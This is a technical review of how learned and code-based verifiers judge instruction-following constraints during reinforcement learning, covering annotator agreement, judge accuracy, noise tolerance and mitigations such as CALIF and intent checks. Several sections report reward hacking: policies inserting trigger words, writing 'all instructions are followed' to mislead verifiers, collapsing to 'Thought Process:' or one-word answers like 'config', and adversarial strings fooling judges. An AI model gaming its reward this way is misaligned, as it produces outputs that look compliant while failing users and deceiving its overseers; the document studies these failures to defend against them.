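In the first round of annotation for *IF-RewardBench*, two people judging the same response agreed on 92% of verdicts, which gives a rough idea of how often people disagree. Most responses satisfy most constraints, so two people who usually answered "followed" would often agree without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67 in that round and 0.87 after cross-checking.

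Some of the initial disagreement must have come from carelessness, since review removed it. But in the second round, annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, and the figures measure their agreement with the final labels. People who read a plausible justification are likely to accept it, so 0.87 probably overstates how well two people would agree on their own. The first-round figure, 0.67, probably understates how well careful people would agree.

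Annotators probably agree less on ordinary requests than on benchmarks, because benchmark developers remove the constraints that are hardest to judge. *IF-RewardBench* excluded instructions with ambiguous or inconsistent constraints. RuVerBench removed about 6% of its original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and its two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of the rest, with a kappa of 0.81. In *MCJudgeBench*, pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.81 to 0.93 on a shared sample. A verifier used in training has to judge every constraint in the prompts, including those a benchmark would exclude.

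*PReMISE* (2026) uses a majority vote of three judge models to check whether a criterion measures a single behavior, has consistent scoring conditions, can be evaluated from the available record, is concrete enough to apply, and makes clear when it applies. Developers could screen their training constraints in the same way. These checks help separate constraints that need more information from those that need an agreed standard. "Use the most up-to-date figures" fails because the record may not include a date or a source, and adding them would fix it. "Make it slightly whimsical" fails because nobody has said how much whimsy is enough, and more context might not help.

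When people disagree about whether a response satisfies a constraint such as "be whimsical", the developer can reasonably either leave the constraint out of the reward or choose a standard and label every example by it. A fixed standard makes the verifier consistent but trains the policy to follow the developer's idea of whimsy, which may not be the user's.

### Longer lists and better responses

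*IF-RewardBench* found that judges ranked responses less accurately when instructions had more constraints and when conversations had four or more turns. This seems to conflict with *MCJudgeBench*, where most judges changed their verdicts most often on instructions with only two constraints, and less often as the number of constraints grew. *MCJudgeBench* suggests that a longer list may divide the task into clearer parts, while two broad constraints may leave more room for interpretation.

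The two findings are compatible because *MCJudgeBench* measures how stable each verdict is, while *IF-RewardBench* measures how well the combined verdicts rank whole responses. As the number of constraints grows, the ranking can get worse even if each verdict is just as accurate. With five constraints and a verifier that is right 85.3% of the time, averaging the verdicts puts a response with one violation ahead of a perfect one 13% of the time. With ten constraints, this rises to 22%, because errors on the other constraints have more chances to outweigh the one real difference.

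Long lists can also make the verdicts worse if the judge handles all the items together. On RuVerBench's coding records, every judge tested lost accuracy, often by more than ten points, when it assessed four or five criteria in one call. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and mixed. IF-Critic, which Wen and colleagues trained to judge whole checklists, did better when it judged the items together, so the problem may depend on the judge's training and the length of the material.

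Judges in *IF-RewardBench* were also worse at ranking responses from stronger models, which are better on average and differ less from one another. *Agentic Reward Modeling* counts how many constraints the worse response in each pair broke and shows a similar effect. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method chose the better response. RewardAgent combines a preference reward model with code checks and a fact check.

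| Method | Three or more broken | Two broken | One broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| o3-mini | 81.9 | 76.3 | 64.6 |
| RewardAgent, with GPT-4o mini | 78.7 | 69.2 | 78.0 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 30 points between the easiest pairs and the hardest. RewardAgent's hardly changed, presumably because a script that counts words works just as well when the word limit is the only thing wrong. (Only 47 pairs had three or more broken constraints, so the first column is the least precise.)

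This is inconvenient for reinforcement learning because judging gets harder as the policy improves. Early in training, a policy may miss several constraints at once, and even a weak judge can tell a bad response from a good one. Later, more of the comparisons involve a single violation, and mistakes in the reward start to matter more.

### What reasoning and voting recover

Written reasoning helps most when the judge is already fairly strong. In *IF-RewardBench*, combining reasoning with a majority vote over five judgments closed about two-fifths of the gap between GLM-4.6's ranking score and the human score, but less than a tenth of the gap for Qwen3-32B. GLM-4.6's score rose from 0.460 with three votes to 0.484 with five, but did not improve further with seven (0.484) or nine (0.480).

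In RuVerBench's experiments, most of the benefit also came from the first three to five votes, and voting helped more on the coding records than on the reports. This is as expected, because voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. It can't supply missing information or correct an error the judge makes every time, such as giving the user's request priority over the system prompt.

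Combining different models could correct more errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar scores on RuVerBench, but their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, independent errors at the judges' error rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The judges therefore share more errors than chance would produce, but most of their errors are their own, and a majority vote among the three would correct many of them.

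That looks more encouraging than Rao and Callison-Burch's result, in which language models almost always repeated a decision model's mistakes. But Rao and Callison-Burch looked only at the mistakes the decision model made with the most confidence, which other models are most likely to share. Running three frontier models on millions of response–constraint pairs would be very expensive, so this method is better suited to labeling a verifier's training data than to computing rewards.

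### What carries over to trained classifiers

A binary classifier should also have difficulty with counting, and may do worse, because it can't write down a running count. Collie scores declined when Ren and colleagues trained without code checks, which supports this.

A classifier that receives only a constraint and a response will, almost by definition, lack information it needs to judge some constraints. This should affect it more than the prompted judges in these benchmarks, which usually had the information but sometimes misused it. Conflicts over which request takes priority should matter less, provided the list of constraints is correct, because the classifier never receives the overruled request.

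Disagreement between people about a constraint also affects the verifier, since a classifier learns whatever standard its labels imply. With pseudo-labels, nobody has chosen that standard, so what counts as whimsical, for example, depends on how the policy happened to respond when asked for whimsy.

Classifiers trained on pseudo-labels are probably lenient toward partial compliance too, but for a different reason than prompted judges. Prompted judges seem to accept partial evidence too readily. Pseudo-labels count every attempt as a success, so a classifier trained on them learns to pass partial attempts, such as the poem that ends on a joke.

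Some findings should not carry over to trained classifiers. A classifier that judges one constraint at a time can't lose accuracy from having several constraints in the same prompt. Repeated votes from one classifier are useless, because its output for a given input never varies. To benefit from voting, a developer would have to train several classifiers on different data or from different base models, which is practical when each verdict takes a fraction of a second. List length still affects rankings, because that effect comes from adding up imperfect verdicts, whatever kind of verifier produces them.

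## What goes wrong when a model is trained against the verifier?

Reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to produce responses that the verifier passes, including those it passes by mistake. The amount of harm depends on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

Suppose a verifier passes a share s of the responses that satisfy a constraint and a share f of those that violate it. If a certain kind of response satisfies the constraint with probability p, its expected reward is

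sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Take s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and suppose that one way of writing cat poems gives a melancholy result 80% of the time and another 50% of the time. The first earns 0.76 on average and the second 0.55. The real difference of 0.30 has shrunk to 0.21, but the better style still earns more. If the errors are random, this holds whenever s is larger than f. (The difference s − f is Youden's J.)

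### Random errors mostly slow training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies this to GRPO. As in the earlier comparison of two judges, the gap in average advantage between good and bad responses is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Bad responses become rarer if J is positive and eventually replace good ones if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts. In the paper's model, a noisy verifier with a positive J eventually produces the same policy as a perfect one, but takes longer.

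The delay can be long, and it grows as the policy improves. When half of the poems are melancholy, the verifier above gives a gap of 1.41, compared with 2.00 for a perfect verifier, so learning runs at about 70% of full speed. When 95% are melancholy, its gap is 2.05, compared with 4.59, and learning runs at 45%. Rad and colleagues also show that ten times as much training eventually cuts the remaining violations a hundredfold if there are no false fails, but only tenfold if there are any.

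Real training runs stop before "eventually", so the measured tolerance matters more. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed, much like a reward that averages separate constraints. They then reversed some of the results at random:

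| Reward used in training | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| Results reversed for a whole group, 10% of the time | 0.891 |
| All of one response's results reversed, 10% of the time | 0.864 |
| Single test results reversed, 10% of the time | 0.854 |
| A 30B model predicts the results | 0.871 |
| A 4B model predicts the results | 0.704 |

The paper's title is based on the third row. When whole groups were reversed, late scores stayed within one point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped sharply from 40%. These results are quite uncertain, as the interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Reversing whole groups is also a mild form of noise, because the comparison between responses in each group is either fully right or exactly backward, and the correct groups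 outnumber the reversed ones.

A constraint verifier that misjudges one constraint in one response is closer to the fifth row, where 10% noise lowered performance by 4.6 points. That row averages only two runs, but it is a better guide than the 20% or 30% figures to how much performance might drop with a classifier that is 85% accurate.

Tolerance for noise also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a math test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. The kind of error matters as well as the amount. With J at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were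 false passes, compared with 20.8 without noise.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The formula assumes that f is the same for every violating response. Suppose a verifier passes 20% of the poems that violate a constraint to be melancholy, and those are the ones that mention rain. Then f is 1 for violating poems that mention rain and 0 for the rest. A policy that learns to mention rain earns the full reward whether or not its poems are melancholy.

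In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built verifiers like this. They trained small models on arithmetic problems with a verifier that passed any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, but stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

The outcomes differ because of the text that accompanied each word. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put it before their usual reasoning, which did no damage. But soon nearly every answer passed, so the responses in a group received the same reward and gave the policy nothing more to learn from. Policies rewarded for "python" learned to write code followed by an invented output, and stopped doing the arithmetic.

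Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage" of a trigger, which is the average advantage, under a correct verifier, of the responses that contain it. Triggers that appear mostly in good answers tend to produce a plateau. Triggers that appear mostly in bad answers cause a collapse if they are common at the start of training, and die out if they are rare. By this reasoning, a verifier that passes any poem mentioning rain would probably cause a plateau, since rain and sadness often appear together.

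The verifier's initial error rate predicted little of what went wrong in training. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. Halving that range, so that it accepted errors in only one direction (either overestimates or underestimates), reduced the initial false passes but led to a worse policy, because the accepted errors now all pushed the policy the same way.

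Systematic false rejections did less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to do arithmetic in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. A constraint verifier that wrongly rejects a certain format would tend to change the policy's format more than its ability to follow the constraint, if another format is available.

These triggers were artificial, and real flaws are not always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined false passes already present in a popular set of unit tests. It found that the flawed tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and that false passes did not increase over 800 steps. Other real verifiers failed badly. One language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from the policy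 trained against it became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

One result in the survey favors classifiers. In a study of math verifiers, simple tricks fooled models that write out their verdicts in up to 77.9% of cases, while models that only output a score stayed reliable, both on a fixed test and in training. This is encouraging for a binary classifier, but the math verifiers compared each response with a known correct answer, which a constraint classifier doesn't have. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues on overall quality, the judges whose rewards rose while the policy got worse were the ones without reasoning.

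### Signs of exploitation with soft constraints

Peng and colleagues published reward curves for the first 200 steps of their training runs. The reward stayed low and grew little when code alone supplied it, but was higher and rose more steeply when a language model alone did. They suggest this may be because a language model verifier is "easier to fit or hack". Yet the policy trained with QwQ-32B alone as the verifier scored two to three points lower on their benchmarks than the one trained with both code and QwQ-32B.

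Exploitation could make the reward rise faster while the policy ends up worse, but there are more ordinary explanations. Each curve shows a reward from a different verifier, so their heights and slopes aren't comparable. Word limits and required keywords may be harder to learn than a clear style. QwQ-32B also counts poorly, and random counting errors could lower the score by two or three points without any exploitation. Higher rewards also don't necessarily mean a better policy. In another pair of curves, an untrained 7B verifier gave higher rewards at the start than QwQ-32B did, presumably because it was lenient, but the policy trained with it was much weaker.

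Showing exploitation requires scoring the same responses with a second, better verifier as training proceeds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* for criteria on medical and science answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with verdicts from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for but that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all judged unmet.

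| Training verifier | Agreement with the three judges at the start | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise may occur because, once a policy has learned most of the criteria it can really meet, false passes make up more of the new credits, even if the verifier's error rate hasn't changed. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising throughout, even while the HealthBench score fell.

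This is the closest published evidence for a verifier that judges one soft requirement at a time, and the accuracy figures are sobering. Ren and colleagues' classifier scored 85.3% on its own test, which was probably easier. That score is closer to GPT-4o-mini's agreement rate than to GPT-OSS-120B's.

The verifiers mostly made three familiar kinds of mistake: they accepted responses that met only part of a requirement, inferred things the response never stated, or accepted responses that were merely on the right general topic. The mix hardly changed during training, and both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. The policy seems to have found more cases of existing weaknesses rather than new weaknesses.

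### Correct verdicts on poor responses

Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the trained policy covered more of the required points but gave answers that were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judges given the list of criteria preferred its answers to the original model's, but judges asked only which answer was better preferred the original's. A better verifier can't fix this, because the current verdicts may all be correct.

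Yoon and colleagues studied the same problem for constraints that code can check. For example, when asked for exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". To find out whether training causes such replies, they compared three pairs of released OLMo 3 models, one before and one after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The training also covered other tasks, so the comparison can't show that the constraint reward was responsible.

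Their own training runs are better evidence. They trained five models or model settings, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with the average of the code checks as the reward. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10.

Individual responses support the numbers. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function in which no word appears more than five times. The original Qwen3-1.7B gave a short, correct explanation that met the constraint. After training, the model answered only "config". Another prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four names with the right markers but gave no definitions.

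The difficulty of obeying an awkward constraint explains only part of the drop in quality. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the original model failed the check and the trained one passed, but it also fell by 1.26 points where both passed. Training had therefore made the policy worse at answering even on prompts where it already complied.

### Rewarding likely answers, within limits

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and response y,

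log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + a constant.

The verifier's reward is a proxy for the first term on the right, which concerns whether the response satisfies the constraints. The reward doesn't include the second term, which is how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. That likelihood is very low for "Config" when someone wants a function explained.

Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. CALIF then computes the average log-probability per token of each, given only the request. These two numbers, ℓ0 and ℓ1, divide the possible values for a new response into three regions:

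| Likelihood of the new response, given the request alone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ0 | Verifier's reward |
| From ℓ0 to ℓ1 | Verifier's reward, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above ℓ1 | 0 |

(If ℓ0 happens to be higher than ℓ1, there is no bonus, and only responses above ℓ1 lose their reward.)

A bonus of 0.1 can matter a lot because it is the only difference between responses that pass the same checks, and GRPO magnifies small differences. The upper limit exists because the most likely text is often repetitive. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood in Qwen3-1.7B, its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Without the lower limit, quality fell to 2.16, the same as with no bonus.

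With both limits, average satisfaction across the five settings rose to 34.64%, and quality was 4.59, slightly above where it started. CALIF gives up more than half of the gain in satisfaction to protect quality, though some of that gain was worth little if answers like "config" are a fair sample. On three other benchmarks, which use written criteria and include soft constraints, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary training on the code checks improved on them in only 14.

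Increasing the KL penalty, which most training setups already include to limit drift from the original model, worked less well than CALIF for Qwen3-1.7B. A penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, barely above the initial 22.2%, while CALIF reached 28.8% at about the same quality.

### Would a learned verifier have the same problem?

Yoon and colleagues trained only on code checks, so their experiments don't test whether the result applies to a learned verifier. It may, because a classifier that never receives the request, like a program that counts words, can't tell whether the response answers it. If the constraint is a melancholy tone, two sad lines about rain should pass whatever the request was.

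Soft constraints may be harder to satisfy with an empty answer, though. A one-word answer like "Config" can't include a case study or suit high school psychology students. Many of the constraints that GPT-4o wrote for Ren and colleagues refer to the subject of the task, so a response that meets them has to be at least partly about that subject. Tone and style constraints offer much less protection against empty answers, and the code-checked constraints in the same reward offer none.

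The results from Ren and colleagues show no collapse in quality, and WritingBench scores rose for seven of their eight policies. But they trained for at most 260 steps with a batch of 96, or about 25,000 prompts if the batch size counts prompts. Yoon and colleagues made up to four passes through 95,373 prompts, roughly 15 times as many. Ren and colleagues' runs against the classifier also mixed in math and science questions. Short runs on mixed data seem to have done little damage, but nobody appears to have shown what a long run against a classifier would do.

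CALIF could be added to a classifier's reward without changing the classifier, because it needs only the original model. A melancholy poem is a less likely answer than a cheerful one to a plain request for a cat poem, but the lower limit allows for this because it comes from a response the original model wrote under the same constraints. If the original model ignored the constraint in that response, the limit would be too high and a melancholy poem might miss the bonus, though it would still earn the classifier's reward.

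### Other safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to check that the response does the task. For example, a policy asked for a blog post title in double angle brackets can reply with the literal text "<<title>>". *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to identify what the user wants and decide whether the response provides it. A response is rewarded only if it passes this intent check and every constraint check.

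The effect was measured with trap instructions, which are written to elicit known shortcuts such as copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries or repeating a letter to reach a word count. With the intent check, the policy took the shortcut on 7.60% of the traps, down from 14.53%. The traps aren't used in the reward, so the policy can't learn to avoid them specifically, but they detect only shortcuts that someone has thought of. An intent check would suit a constraint classifier well because it takes one call to a larger model per response, however many constraints there are. However, a response that the check rejects by mistake loses its whole reward.

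A preference reward model can also supply the missing judgment of quality. Sparrow's developers added one to their rule model, and Pyatkin and colleagues combined one with code checks. Guo and colleagues object that this improves general performance but weakens instruction following. Yoon and colleagues tested a similar design, in which a 30B judge awarded a bonus for quality. With an 8B Tülu 3 model, the bonus led to higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge used the same grading prompt as the final evaluation, which probably raised the quality score.

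A developer can add criteria against tricks the policy is known to use. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found their policy adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the verifier. They added two criteria to every prompt, one requiring a clean response without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requiring that the last sentence not be cut off. They report that this fully solved the problem, and that their trained verifier was harder to fool than the same model without training, but they support both claims with only a few examples and no measured rates. The new criteria also had unusual force because the reward was all-or-nothing, so breaking either one lost the whole reward instead of the tenth it would lose in an average over ten criteria.

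Occasionally using a better verifier helps with some errors. When Egashira and colleagues switched to a correct verifier once every 10 steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the correct verifier every second step, and even then the policy usually kept using the trigger word alongside its proper reasoning. No verifier is fully correct for soft constraints, but a developer could use a frontier model instead. At little expense, the developer could also have a frontier model score a few hundred responses at regular intervals, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and stop training when its scores level off.

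The remaining option is to retrain the verifier on the policy's new responses, since a verifier's accuracy changes with what it judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In another study, researchers collected strings of text that made a judge approve wrong answers, then trained it to reject them. False passes during reinforcement learning fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses happened again. But a fresh search found new strings that made the retrained judges approve wrong answers 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

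The pseudo-labels that Ren and colleagues use can't correct the classifier, because every response written during reinforcement learning would be labeled 1. If the policy has learned to pass by calling a cheerful poem "melancholy", retraining on these labels would make the classifier more confident in accepting such poems. A person or a stronger model has to label the new responses, starting with those the classifier scores highest.
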